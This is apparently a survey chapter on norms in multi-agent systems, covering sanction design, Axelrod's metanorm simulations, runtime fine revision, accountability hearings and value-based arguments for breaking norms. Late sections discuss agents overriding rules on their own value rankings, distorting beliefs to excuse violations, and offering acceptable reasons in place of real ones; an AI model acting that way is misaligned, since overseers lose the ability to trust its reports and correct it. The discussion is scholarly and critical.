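In the hotel dispute, the enforcers always find out where the traveller slept, and a threat works unless the traveller argues that the beach is worth more. Many systems have neither such good information nor time for an argument, so their designers have to set a punishment in advance that will deter even an agent that expects to get away with most violations.

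### The price of a violation

Suppose an agent gains *G* by violating a norm instead of complying with it. Enforcers detect a violation with probability *p* and then impose a punishment that costs the agent *s*. If the agent complies, it receives a reward worth *r*. Violating is worth *G* − *ps* on average and complying is worth *r*, so a self-interested agent complies when

*ps* + *r* ≥ *G*

For example, if *G* is 6 and *p* is 0.25, *s* must be at least 6 / 0.25 = 24 without a reward. A reward of 2 leaves only 4 for the threat to offset, so *s* can fall to 4 / 0.25 = 16. Each unit of reward replaces four units of punishment because the agent is sure of the reward but expects the punishment only one time in four.

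Bench-Capon likewise argues in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* that if agents think they have a 50 per cent chance of being caught, a fine may need to be twice as large as it would be if detection were certain. The deterrent effect depends on the agents' own estimate of their chance of being caught, so a camera does not deter agents who don't know about it.

The chance of punishment may also depend on how many agents break the norm at once. Bench-Capon imagines two machine gunners ordered to hold their position. A sniper behind them will shoot deserters but has time to hit only one. A gunner who runs alone will die, but if both run, each has an even chance of surviving, so each gunner's choice depends on what he expects the other to do. Similarly, an enforcer that can handle one case a day may deter agents that act separately but not agents that all violate the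 norm on the same day.

Agents also differ in how much they gain from a violation, so a fine that deters one agent may be an acceptable fee to another. Bench-Capon suggests that library fines can suit everyone, because the library may prefer the income to an unborrowed book and the reader may be glad to keep the book longer. Parking fines suit the authority that collects them, while some drivers pay and others avoid parking illegally. But no revenue could compensate for a train crash, and some agent will always find it worth paying a fine to enter a tunnel out of turn. Legal systems tend to punish violations this serious with prison, which costs the enforcer money instead of raising it.

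A fine sets the same price on a violation for every agent and affects any agent that wants money. For a punishment aimed at one intention, like Modgil and Luck's, *s* is zero if the agent lacks that intention, so even certain detection would not deter it. *s* is also low if the agent can realise the intention another way. But a targeted punishment can deter a rich agent that would ignore a fine, if the enforcer knows what the agent intends.

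### Choosing a sanction

Sanctions differ in source, form and purpose. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) distinguish three sources: a central authority, agents that police others, and agents that each enforce the norms on themselves. They consider a central authority impractical in large, widely distributed systems. Modgil and Luck's enforcers are closest to the agents that police others.

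A sanction may be negative, such as a fine or expulsion, or positive, such as a laptop given as a reward. It may compensate for harm, deter or encourage behavior, or prevent a repeat violation. A fine for a late library book can both compensate the library and deter future late returns. Expulsion prevents further violations even by an agent that no fine would deter.

An agent that polices others has to decide whether a sanction is appropriate. Yan and colleagues describe a process with five parts:

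- A detector notices actions that the norms regulate.
- An evaluator determines whether the action complied with the norms, then uses the record of earlier sanctions and their results to choose a sanction or to choose none.
- An executor applies the sanction.
- A controller checks whether the sanction changed the agent's later behaviour.
- A legislator revises the norms and sanctions in the light of the record.

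Yan and colleagues also extended a programming language for norms so that designers can write sanctions as separate rules with their own conditions. In their example, an agent, Alice, has three seconds to complete a task and owes a fine if she fails, unless she is in an emergency. Another agent, Bob, then has two seconds to collect the fine, or he faces removal from the system. Alice's excuse works because the designer anticipated emergencies. In Modgil and Luck's framework, she could also offer an excuse that nobody had foreseen.

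### Rewards compared with punishments

As more agents comply with a norm, enforcing it through punishment takes fewer resources, while enforcing it through rewards takes more. Suppose 100 agents would each gain 6 from a violation. To get them all to comply through rewards alone, the system has to give out 600 every time the norm applies. If a punishment of 24 deters them all, the enforcers never impose it, and the system only uses resources on checks. When hardly anyone complies, the system gives out few rewards, but enforcers who rely on punishment have to pursue nearly everyone.

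Bench-Capon suggests that punishments are more common than rewards because rewards visibly cost money and fines may raise it. He adds that this comparison leaves out the cost of enforcement, since the authority has to detect a violation and produce evidence of it before punishing it. Under a reward scheme, the agent itself supplies evidence that it complied, an idea he takes from earlier work by Boer. Rewards may therefore be more effective, and even cheaper, where violations are hard to detect. In an open system, however, someone still has to check that the evidence is genuine.

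Reward and punishment sometimes differ only in presentation. In Bench-Capon's example, a passport costs $100, with a 10 per cent discount for applying three months ahead. Applicants would pay the same amounts if the passport cost $90, with a $10 surcharge for late applications. An agent that compares only the totals will treat the two schemes alike, though people may not.

The reward can also come from another agent that benefits. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. But if one player could promise the other 2 for cooperating, the first could defect and keep 5 − 2 = 3, while the second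 would get 0 + 2 = 2. Both would get more than 1, although the standard game does not allow such agreements.

Rewards and punishments also teach agents different things. A reward shows an agent what it should do, but the agent may stop complying when the rewards end. A punishment shows that an action was wrong but not necessarily what would have been right, and an agent that escapes punishment learns that the risk is lower than it thought.

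Some norms need neither punishment nor reward. Drivers don't much mind which side of the road they use as long as everyone uses the same side. Once the others keep left, a driver gains nothing by keeping right, so *G* is negative and the condition for compliance holds without any sanction.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Where agents do gain from violating norms, someone has to punish them and accept a loss for doing so. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a simulation to test whether norms could survive if ordinary agents did the punishing. *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) repeated and extended his experiments.

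Axelrod's population had 20 agents, each with levels of boldness and vengefulness between 0 and 1. In every generation, each agent had four opportunities to violate a norm, each with a randomly chosen chance of being seen. The agent violated the norm if its boldness was greater than that chance. A violation gave the agent 3 points and took 1 point from every other agent. Each agent that saw the violation punished the violator with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. For each punishment, the violator lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2.

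Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average produced two copies in the next generation, and those more than one standard deviation below it produced none. The rest produced one copy each. Each copy had a 1 per cent chance of a random mutation in its boldness or vengefulness. A norm took hold if the agents became vengeful and timid, and it collapsed if they became bold and unwilling to punish.

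Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. Agents could now punish any agent that saw a violation and did not punish it. As before, the punished agent lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Nobody was punished for failing to enforce the metanorm.

The metanorm seemed to solve the problem in Axelrod's runs of 100 generations. But *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) found that longer runs or small changes to the model could reverse his results. The table gives the main results as Mahmoud and colleagues report them.

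| Whom the agents punish | Generations | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| violators only | 100 | Axelrod, 5 runs | norm partly established in 1, collapsed in 2 |
| violators only | 1,000,000 | Mahmoud and colleagues, 10 runs | norm collapsed in all |
| violators and non-punishers | 1,000,000 | Galan and Izquierdo, 1,000 runs | norm collapsed in nearly 70% |
| violators and non-punishers | 1,000,000 | Mahmoud and colleagues, 1,000 runs | norm collapsed in 128 runs, or 13% |

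The punishments were easily strong enough to outweigh the gain from a violation. If each of the other 19 agents has a 50 per cent chance of seeing a violation, and their average vengefulness is *V*, the violator expects to lose 19 × 0.5 × *V* × 9 = 85.5*V* points. This exceeds the gain of 3 once *V* is above about 0.035, so the agents need to punish only about one in every 28 violations they see.

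The norm collapsed because agents became unwilling to punish. Agents lose points when they punish, so those that leave it to others do slightly better, and when violations are rare, a lack of vengefulness has no immediate consequences. Vengefulness falls until a mutation produces a bold agent, which violates the norm unpunished and multiplies. A single vengeful agent cannot then restore the norm. The other 19 agents commit 76 violations per generation, and if the vengeful agent punishes half of them, it loses 76 points while each violator loses only 18 on average.

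The difference between 70 and 13 per cent comes from how agents are copied when nobody violates the norm and every agent scores zero. Under Axelrod's rule, which Galan and Izquierdo followed, all agents then count as high scorers and produce two copies each. The population is then cut back to 20 at random, which can sharply change its average vengefulness. Mahmoud and colleagues instead had each agent produce one copy. Lowering the mutation rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raised the share of collapses to 40 per cent, but at 0.01 per cent the norm survived in all 1,000 runs.

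These percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often norms would collapse in a real system. The finding that the metanorm helps a norm last, but does not guarantee it, is better supported. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results. It also found that the metanorm worked better when agents could punish violators and non-punishers at different rates than when a single level of vengefulness governed both.

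Designers of real systems usually cannot delete agents and copy others, so Mahmoud and colleagues also let unsuccessful agents imitate successful ones. When agents copied the single best performer, the norm was established within 100 rounds but collapsed in runs of a million. The best performer may be a cheat who has escaped detection, and that strategy fails once everybody adopts it. When each agent instead copied a randomly chosen agent with an above-average score, the norm survived in every run. However, agents in these runs could punish a non-punisher without having seen the original violation. When Mahmoud and colleagues removed that unrealistic ability, norms again tended to collapse.

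Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that agents unwilling to punish could pay a levy to a central enforcer. The levy can be small if violations are rare. Modgil and Luck also leave punishment to specialised enforcers, but they assume that the enforcers will do their job. Yan and colleagues' rule for removing Bob is one way to make sure that they do.

### Changing sanctions while the system runs

The designer of an open system rarely knows how much each agent would gain by violating a norm. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) developed a program that adjusts the sanction while the system runs. They tested it on a simulated ring road with two lanes, a speed limit and a fine for speeding.

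The simulation had one type of cautious driver and three types of "brave" driver, who would pay at most 2, 1 or 0 units to drive fast. If each type makes up a quarter of the drivers, 75 per cent of them have a reason to speed when the fine is 0. A fine of 1 reduces this to 50 per cent, a fine of 2 to 25 per cent, and a fine of 3 to none.

The road's managers had two objectives, to keep lap times reasonably short and to have less than 10 per cent of the cars at a standstill. The speed limit was only a means to these ends. Let *v* be the probability that the norm is violated, *a* the probability of meeting the objectives when drivers obey it, and *b* the probability when they violate it. The overall probability of success is

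*P* = *a*(1 − *v*) + *bv*

and the norm is effective if *P* is above a chosen target τ. The program estimates these probabilities from traffic data. If obedience helps (*a* > *b*), it looks for a fine that will reduce violations, and if obedience does harm, it looks for one that will increase them. A more refined strategy also estimates how much *v* has to change:

Δ*v* = (τ − *P*) / (*b* − *a*)

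In an illustrative case where *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.1, *P* is 0.63. To reach a target of 0.7, *v* has to rise by about 0.23, so the program should lower the fine until about a third of drivers speed.

In the experiments, the road had either 40 or 100 cars, with or without an obstacle. Each of these four conditions had four possible fines, which gave the program 256 combinations to search. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested two speed limits and three mixes of drivers, starting the search from every combination of fines. The refined strategy found a suitable set of fines in 4.98 steps on average, and the simpler one took 14.73. Three search methods that did not learn from the traffic data averaged 92.39 steps, although the best of them took 31.48.

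Full compliance was not always best. When most drivers were cautious and the speed limit was only 3 metres per second, just 10 of the 256 combinations met the target, and all 10 required some speeding in at least three of the four conditions. With few cars and an obstacle, for instance, the violation rate had to be between 9 and 17 per cent. This supports Modgil and Luck's claim that violations can serve a system better than compliance. But the fine controls only how many drivers speed, whereas a system that used argument could also take into account which of them have a good reason.

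The program knew what each type of driver would pay, detected violations perfectly and had only one norm to manage, advantages that an open system might not offer. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020) took the same approach in *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems*. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) revised the norms themselves, using data from the running system to rewrite prohibitions that have conditions and deadlines.

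### Hearings after a violation

Large punishments make an enforcer's mistakes more harmful. In the example with a 25 per cent chance of detection, an innocent agent punished by mistake loses 24, four times what a violator would have gained. Modgil and Luck's dialogue lets an agent correct the enforcer's beliefs before anyone acts. Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that agents should also be able to explain themselves afterwards.

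One approach adopts a three-phase process from research on public accountability. The agent first gives an account of what it did. The party entitled to that account then questions the agent, which can defend its conduct and point out circumstances beyond its control. Finally, the questioner reaches a judgment and may have the failure corrected, require compensation, punish those responsible or change procedures to prevent a repeat. An agent that was not at fault may still have to change how it works.

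Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with a fictional earthquake. A robot delivers medical supplies hours late, and the condition of the wounded gets much worse. When the human operator asks for an explanation, the robot says it took a longer route to make way for a rescue and then met a hazard missing from its map. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot answers that a norm allows such requests only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and sends a large drone with the urgent supplies. No punishment, however large, would have prevented this delay, because the robot had obeyed its norm.

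The operator also orders more frequent mapping flights and postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for them. A few days later, several drones stop working. A supervisor holds the operator accountable and introduces a norm that operators must consult a technician before reducing maintenance.

Hearings take time, so they are not worth holding for every failure. If a taxi ride that should take at most 30 minutes takes 31, the passenger will probably overlook the delay, unless it made them miss an expensive flight. Agents also have to keep records of their decisions in case someone asks about them later, and they may not know beforehand which details will matter. Each hearing can also add procedures that burden agents that did nothing wrong.

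Agents might also blame every failure on bad luck. Human institutions deal with such excuses by asking whether someone followed best practice. For example, if a once-in-100-years storm floods the streets, a city council may be able to defend having built drains for a once-in-20-years storm. Cranefield and Oren leave open how software agents should represent best practice and how it should change over time. They have not built a complete system, but they suggest testing one in a simulated rescue that gradually becomes harder, so that the agents would need hearings to maintain their performance.

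## Arguing from values that a norm should be kept or broken

In the Hawaii dispute, the traveller's best argument against the hotel norm was that the project had plenty of money. This argument is good because the norm presumably exists to save money, which matters less when there is money to spare. Modgil and Luck's framework does not represent the purpose of a norm, but Bench-Capon and Modgil's later work makes it central. They argue that an agent in an open system should reason about the values a norm serves, such as safety, progress or justice. If compliance would damage those values, the agent should consider breaking the norm and look for the best way to do so.

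A BDI agent can explain why a desire is active, for instance because Hawaii will be hot, but not why it has that desire in the first place. If the agent wants things because they promote its values, it can justify its desires as well as its actions.

### Sanctions that deter the wrong violations

Bench-Capon and Modgil object that sanctions can deter justified violations. This follows from Bench-Capon's earlier account, in which a sanction changes the state that a violation leads to, so that the violation damages something the agent cares about. The agent then has a new reason to comply, whether or not complying is a good idea in the circumstances.

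The effect is worst when the violation would benefit somebody else. Suppose a driver can avoid hitting a pedestrian only by crossing the centre line, and a camera automatically fines anyone who crosses it. A fine that deters drivers who would gain from overtaking illegally will also deter a selfish driver from swerving, because that driver gains nothing by it. A driver who cares more about the pedestrian than about the money will swerve anyway, but designers use sanctions because they cannot count on agents to have such values.

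Bench-Capon and Modgil accept the evidence from simulations that norms collapse without punishment, and they do not want to abolish it. A system could keep its punishments and still allow justified violations if agents could expect a good excuse to be accepted, as they might in Modgil and Luck's dialogue or in Cranefield and Oren's hearings.

Bench-Capon (2020), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, observes that multi-agent systems generally give agents no opportunity to defend themselves. He argues that an agent that reasons from values would be well placed to do so, because it can point to the values it prioritised. A rule-following agent can say only that it obeyed its rules, and a utility-maximising agent only that it maximised its utility function.

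### Values and audiences

A value-based argumentation framework adds values to Dung's arguments and attacks:

(*Args*, *R*, *V*, *val*)

*V* is a set of values, and *val* assigns to each argument the value it promotes. A ranking of the values represents an audience. The term comes from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that the acceptance of an argument depends partly on the people it addresses. If >ₐ is the ranking of audience *a*, then

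*A* defeats *B* for *a* if (*A*, *B*) ∈ *R* and it is not the case that *val*(*B*) >ₐ *val*(*A*)

An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's, so it succeeds when both arguments promote the same value. Dung's definitions of admissible sets and preferred extensions then apply to the successful attacks, which are called defeats.

Suppose that in the hotel dispute Beach promotes enjoyment and Cheap promotes thrift. The two arguments attack each other, so an audience that puts enjoyment first accepts Beach, and one that puts thrift first accepts Cheap. If both arguments promoted enjoyment, each would defeat the other and the ranking could not break the tie. An audience with a complete ranking has exactly one preferred extension, which is never empty, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

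A ranking of values should not settle questions of fact. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) models a dispute over whether a bank must refund a customer. The bank argues that the customer negligently shared login details, and the customer makes an opposing argument. The bank's argument promotes due diligence, and the two arguments attack each other. If the court breaks this tie by ranking values, its values help decide whether the customer was negligent, which is at least partly a question of fact. Bench-Capon and Modgil's agents avoid this problem by settling their beliefs about the situation before they consult their values, much as Modgil and Luck's agents argue about beliefs before goals.

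### Finding the arguments in a transition system

To work out which values an action would affect, the agent needs a model of what might happen next. Bench-Capon and Modgil use an action-based alternating transition system with values, or AATS+V. Each transition from one state to another represents a joint action, which is simply what all the agents do at the same time, whether or not they coordinate. The system consists of:

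- a set of states *Q*, including an initial state *q*₀
- a set of agents *Ag*, and a set of possible actions for each agent
- a function ρ that gives the states in which each action is possible
- a function τ, where τ(*q*, *j*) is the state that results from joint action *j* in state *q*
- a set Φ of basic facts, and a function π that gives the facts that hold in each state
- a set of values *V*
- a function δ that labels the transitions with their effects on the values

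For a transition from *q* to *q*′ and a value *v*,

δ(*q*, *q*′, *v*) ∈ {+, −, =}

where + means that the transition promotes the value, − that it demotes it, and = that it does neither. The designer can also attach a value to an action that is good or bad in itself, whatever it leads to.

The agent turns these labels into arguments by filling in templates. Bench-Capon and Modgil list six templates for taking part in a joint action and six against. One reason to take part is that the action would achieve some goal φ and so promote *v*. Another is that it would make it possible to promote *v* on the next move. A reason against is that the action would undo φ and so demote *v*, or would risk this happening on the next move. An objector can then question whether the current state is as described, whether the action would have the stated result, whether that result achieves the goal, and whether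 the goal promotes the value. The agent puts these arguments and objections into a value-based framework and evaluates them using its own ranking of values.

An agent controls only its own part of a joint action, so it must also judge what the others will do. The labels record whether a transition promotes a value but not by how much, so if safety ranks above progress, a slight threat to safety outweighs any amount of progress. Bench-Capon and Modgil acknowledge that degrees of promotion may matter but leave them to further research.

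### The ant and the grasshopper

In Aesop's fable, an ant works all summer while a grasshopper plays. When winter comes, the grasshopper has no food, the ant refuses to share, and the grasshopper dies. In Bench-Capon and Modgil's model, either agent can work or play. Summer food is free, while growing food for the winter takes all summer and produces a surplus, which the agents eat at a feast because it will not keep. The model starts with four values, the life and the pleasure of each agent. An agent deciding what to do in summer has four arguments:

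- It should not play, because playing risks its life.
- It should work, because working makes a later feast possible.
- It should play, because playing is pleasant now.
- It should not work, because working is unpleasant now.

An agent that ranks its life above its pleasure will work unless it is very fond of risk. An agent that plays will survive only if the other agent works and then gives up some pleasure to share the food. A society can turn this conclusion into a norm that forbids playing. If everyone obeys, the cycle of work and feasting can continue indefinitely.

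Some agents will still be tempted to play and hope for charity, so Bench-Capon and Modgil add a second norm that forbids giving food to an agent that played. To justify refusing food, they introduce justice as a new value. Refusing promotes justice because the grasshopper chose to play and now wants to benefit from the ant's work. An ant that ranks justice above the grasshopper's life therefore has a principled reason to let it die. An ant that refused only because it wanted to feast would be putting its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life, which Bench-Capon and Modgil consider selfish.

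The parable of the Prodigal Son has the same structure but the opposite ending. A son wastes his inheritance, returns destitute and asks for forgiveness, and his father takes him back. To represent the father's choice, Bench-Capon and Modgil add mercy as a value and rank it above justice. They also offer a compromise in which an agent must grant the first request for food and refuse later ones. The model must then record past violations, because the right response depends on how the hungry agent came to need food.

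Bench-Capon and Modgil go on to criticise the society they have built. Its members work so hard that the feasts only make up for the displeasure of working, and anyone who lives differently risks death. In a richer version of the story, the ants enjoy the grasshopper's singing and agree to support it through the winter. This requires a norm that agents must honour agreements. If the harvest fails, an ant must starve or break its promise, and Bench-Capon and Modgil think the ant could justify either choice. They quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need may lawfully take another's property. But an ant that has a surplus and still refuses to support the grasshopper has no morally acceptable defence.

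### An obstacle in the road

The second example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves safety and progress. A car comes up behind a stationary obstacle while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane, and both can still stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions. The relevant values are each driver's progress and safety, and pedestrians' safety.

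| What the driver does | What the oncoming driver does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| continues or slows down | anything (10 joint actions) | the driver hits the obstacle and loses both progress and safety |
| stops | anything (5) | the driver stays safe but makes no progress |
| changes lane | continues or slows down (2) | a head-on collision harms the progress and safety of both |
| changes lane | stops (1) | the driver gets past, and only the oncoming driver's progress suffers |
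| changes lane | changes lane (1) | the oncoming driver loses both progress and safety |
| changes lane | mounts the pavement (1) | pedestrians may be hurt |
| mounts the pavement | anything (5) | pedestrians may be hurt |

The first 15 joint actions comply with the rule, but the driver loses progress in all of them. Changing lane works well only if the oncoming driver stops. A driver who ranks safety first will stop and wait, while one who ranks progress first might change lane and hope the other driver is less reckless. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect most people to obey the rule here.

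If no vehicle is coming, the driver can change lane without endangering anybody. This is better than stopping, which delays the journey, and better than mounting the pavement, where there may be pedestrians. The driver should therefore break the rule by crossing the centre line.

When the road is empty, changing lane is at least as good as the alternatives on every value, so any reasonable ranking of the values leads to the same choice. The ranking matters when another vehicle is approaching, but then the agent also has to estimate whether that vehicle will stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that the agent could argue about the other driver's likely behaviour or calculate expected values. They work through the example by hand and don't test it in a simulation.

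### Whose ranking counts

In his 2020 paper, Bench-Capon has the designer supply the agent's values and their ranking, but the designer needs a source for both. Bench-Capon and Modgil think an agent's choices should be acceptable to the society in which it acts, so they look for the ranking that prevails in that society.

Court decisions are one source of value rankings, since judges often have to prefer one value to another. An earlier program, AGATHA, searched for the theory, including a ranking of values, that best explained a set of cases. Another method starts with the arguments that ought to win and uses a dialogue game to find the audiences that would accept them. Bench-Capon and Modgil do not propose machine learning, because it finds rules that hold in many cases and they are interested in exceptions. In law, a single high court decision can establish an exception.

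Fables and parables are a second source, because they were written to recommend particular priorities. Agents can also argue directly about the ranking, using Modgil's extended frameworks, in which an argument can attack an attack between other arguments.

These sources can disagree. The fable favours justice and the parable favours mercy, so a designer who consulted both would still have to choose. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* points out that courts may rank values differently and that their rankings may change over time. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) offers a way to measure how far parties with different rankings agree, but the designer cannot use that measure alone to decide whom to follow.

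A society's prevailing ranking of values may also be bad. When Bench-Capon and Modgil extend the ant's world to a feudal society, they derive a ranking that puts the deference of the poor above justice. An agent that learned its values from that society's courts and stories would help keep the poor subordinate.

Agents may be better off not all sharing one ranking of values, even a good one. Bench-Capon and Modgil warn that a single ranking would impose the designer's morality on everyone, and they think some diversity may be useful. An example in Bench-Capon's earlier paper on transition systems supports their view. Two trains wait at opposite ends of a tunnel that has room for only one. Each driver considers immediate progress, long-term progress (which a crash would end) and safety. A driver can rank these values in six ways, and enters the tunnel only under the two rankings that put immediate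 progress first.

If both drivers rank their values in the same order, two of the six possible orders lead to a crash and the other four leave both trains waiting forever. Drivers with different rankings may avoid these outcomes by luck, but a norm that gives one direction priority avoids them reliably. Reasoning from values therefore cannot replace norms when agents need to predict one another's behaviour.

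### Can an agent justify any violation?

Almost anything an agent wants to do promotes some value. If the agent can choose how to rank values, it can put that value first and present a selfish violation of a norm as a principled one. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) is open to this objection because it defines acceptable actions relative to the agent's own values, so an agent with bad values could act acceptably by its own standard.

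Bench-Capon and Modgil reply that only some rankings are morally acceptable. They allow rankings to differ between societies and over time but reject the extreme relativist position that "anything goes". A ranking is not acceptable if it excuses the ant from paying for singing it asked for when the ant has food to spare.

Bench-Capon's 2020 paper makes this limit more precise with psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and shelter at level 1 to self-fulfilment at level 5. An agent is selfish if it puts its own need above another's more basic need, and altruistic if it puts the other's more basic need first. It is sacrificial if it puts another's need above a more basic need of its own, which is admirable but not required. A player that expects the worker to give up its communal feast is selfish, because the feast meets a level 3 need and playing all summer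 meets a need at level 4 or 5.

The hierarchy rules out some excuses, but it doesn't settle the hardest question in the story, which is whether the ant may refuse to share its food in winter. The grasshopper's need for food is a level 1 need, so under the hierarchy alone, the ant should share. Bench-Capon again appeals to justice to permit a refusal, and treats the choice between strict justice and limited tolerance as a matter of preference.

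Restricting the ranking of values is also not enough if an agent can add new ones. Bench-Capon and Modgil introduce justice when they need a reason to refuse the grasshopper and mercy when they need a reason to help it. An agent with the same freedom could invent a value to suit its purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil recognise that the set of values has to be acceptable too, but most of the methods they describe are for finding a ranking.

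An agent with excellent values can still reach a convenient conclusion by adjusting its beliefs. A driver who ranks pedestrians' safety first could drive onto the pavement after deciding that nobody will be walking there at night. Bench-Capon takes from the philosopher R. M. Hare the worry that people under stress "cook" their moral reasoning to suit themselves. He thinks artificial agents should be immune because they do not suffer from stress, but even a calm agent has a motive to distort its beliefs if it gains from a violation. Other agents that supply it with information may also deceive it.

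Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models?*, argue that agents should sometimes break rules for the good of others, but warn that an agent that broke them for every small gain would drive recklessly. They asked people whether to give a COVID-19 vaccine to someone at high risk, as the rules required, or to a celebrity who might persuade many others to accept it. Neither strict rule-following nor maximising the total benefit fully explained the answers. Ramanayake and colleagues also suggest that if an agent repeatedly tries to override a rule, its designers should consider whether the rule needs changing.

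### Reasons that other people can accept

One way to limit self-serving excuses is to ask what other people would accept. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the norm against cutting in line. They analysed answers from 301 people, each of whom judged cases at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. For instance, a customer can probably skip the line to replace a dropped soup spoon, but probably not to get a soda.

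The participants also estimated the benefit to the person cutting in, the cost to those waiting, and what would happen if everyone were free to do the same. The last estimate shows which excuses work only while few people use them. Awad and colleagues stress that they are describing what people think is right, which may differ from what is right.

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) tests whether agents do better if they choose their reasons with the listener's values in mind. In a simulated pandemic, 200 agents decided whether to wear masks and explained their decisions to one another. Half valued only health and half valued only freedom. An observer accepted an explanation if the information in it would have led the observer to act the same way, and otherwise could penalise the agent.

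In one society the agents shared everything they knew, and in a second they shared the rules behind their decisions. In a third they also shared their rules but left out private facts unrelated to either party's values. Over ten runs of 30,000 steps, observers accepted 60 per cent of explanations in the third society and 58 per cent in each of the others. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average payoff was 0.70 in the third society, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 in the other two. Agents in the third society also withheld a quarter of their private information, while agents in the others revealed practically all of it.

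The gain in acceptance was small, and some of the improvement came from agents learning to give up their own goals after others rejected their explanations. The agents could also recognise each other's values, which would be difficult in an open system. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can justify its behaviour without revealing everything. This protects privacy, but could also let an agent give an acceptable reason in place of its real one.

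A more radical alternative drops the single audience. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person affected by an action supplies reasons for or against it, each weighted by how strongly the action promotes or violates one of that person's values. The framework compares these reasons in pairs and never adds them up, so many weak objections cannot outweigh a single strong one.

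In the paper's example, a household assistant knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's autonomy a weight of 2, so the assistant keeps the secret. The comparison assumes that a weight of 3 means the same for both people, although they may use the scale differently.

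It also gives them a motive to exaggerate. If the partner claimed a weight of 4, the assistant would reveal the secret. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that agents could manipulate their preferences this way to control which arguments win. They suggest that in practice designers would usually set the weights or infer them from context, which would again leave designers to decide whose values matter most.

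## Weighing goals, norms and penalties across whole plans

The traveller in the Hawaii dispute can see its conflict by comparing two hotels. Other conflicts appear only over a sequence of actions. An employee who accepts company money for an exam breaks no rule, but taking the money may oblige them to attend a meeting that clashes with the exam. Modgil and Luck leave planning out of their model, so their agents argue about goals without working out what else each goal would require or trigger.

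*Argumentation-based Normative Practical Reasoning*, by Shams, De Vos and colleagues, gives a small example. An agent wants a qualification, for which it must pay a fee, take a test and attend an interview. It also wants to go on strike, for which it must join the union, stay out of the office and attend no company meeting. If it pays the fee with company money, it is obliged to attend a company meeting within two time units. Once it goes to the interview, it is forbidden to attend the meeting for three time units. The table shows five plans and when each action starts.

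| Plan | Actions | Goals achieved | Norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take the money (0), meeting (1), test (2), interview (3) | qualification | none |
| 2 | take the money (0), interview (1), test (2) | qualification | duty to attend |
| 3 | take the money (0), interview (1), meeting (2), test (3) | qualification | ban on attending |
| 4 | join the union (0) | strike | none |
| 5 | join the union (0), take the money (1), interview (2), test (3) | both | duty to attend |

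Plans 1 and 3 contain the same four actions, and whether the agent breaks a norm depends only on their order. Plan 5 achieves the most but breaks the duty to attend. Whether it is the best plan depends on how the agent ranks the strike relative to that duty.

### Arguing about sequences of actions

*Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning*, by Oren, had already used arguments to reason about whole sequences of actions. He uses the same kind of transition system as Bench-Capon and Modgil, in which each step is a joint action by all the agents. His arguments come from nine schemes, which are templates with blanks for the actions, goals and norms. Each scheme has "critical questions" that show where an opponent can attack it.

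Oren uses nine argument schemes. The first is used to propose a sequence of actions. Agents can carry out only one sequence, so every proposal attacks every other. The second is used to argue for a sequence because it achieves a goal that a rival sequence misses, and the third to argue against a sequence because it violates a norm that a rival complies with. The fourth is used to argue that a permission cancels a violation. The other five express preferences, for example that an agent would rather achieve a certain goal than avoid a certain violation. Oren evaluates the arguments in Modgil's extended framework, so the preferences can also be attacked.

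In Oren's example, a woman can go to work or visit her sick mother, and her boss can fire her or keep her on. She wants to see her mother and keep her job. The boss wants the work done and has a duty not to fire her, but has permission to fire her if she stays away from work. Without further preferences, several outcomes are acceptable. If visiting her mother takes priority over keeping her job, the only acceptable outcome is that she does both. Oren calls this result odd and traces it to a missing preference. The permission removes an objection to firing her but gives the boss no reason to do it. If the boss also has the goal that she lose her job when the work is not done, she loses it by visiting her mother. Because of the permission, the boss does not also have to argue that this goal outweighs the duty not to fire her.

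Oren agrees with Modgil and Luck that a norm does not motivate an agent by itself. For him, a norm expresses the wishes of its "creditor", the agent or group owed the duty. The agent that bears the duty may comply because it fears a sanction or cares what the creditor thinks. However, his framework merges all the agents' preferences into one set and looks for a sequence they all favour. It cannot represent agents that each choose their best response to what the others do.

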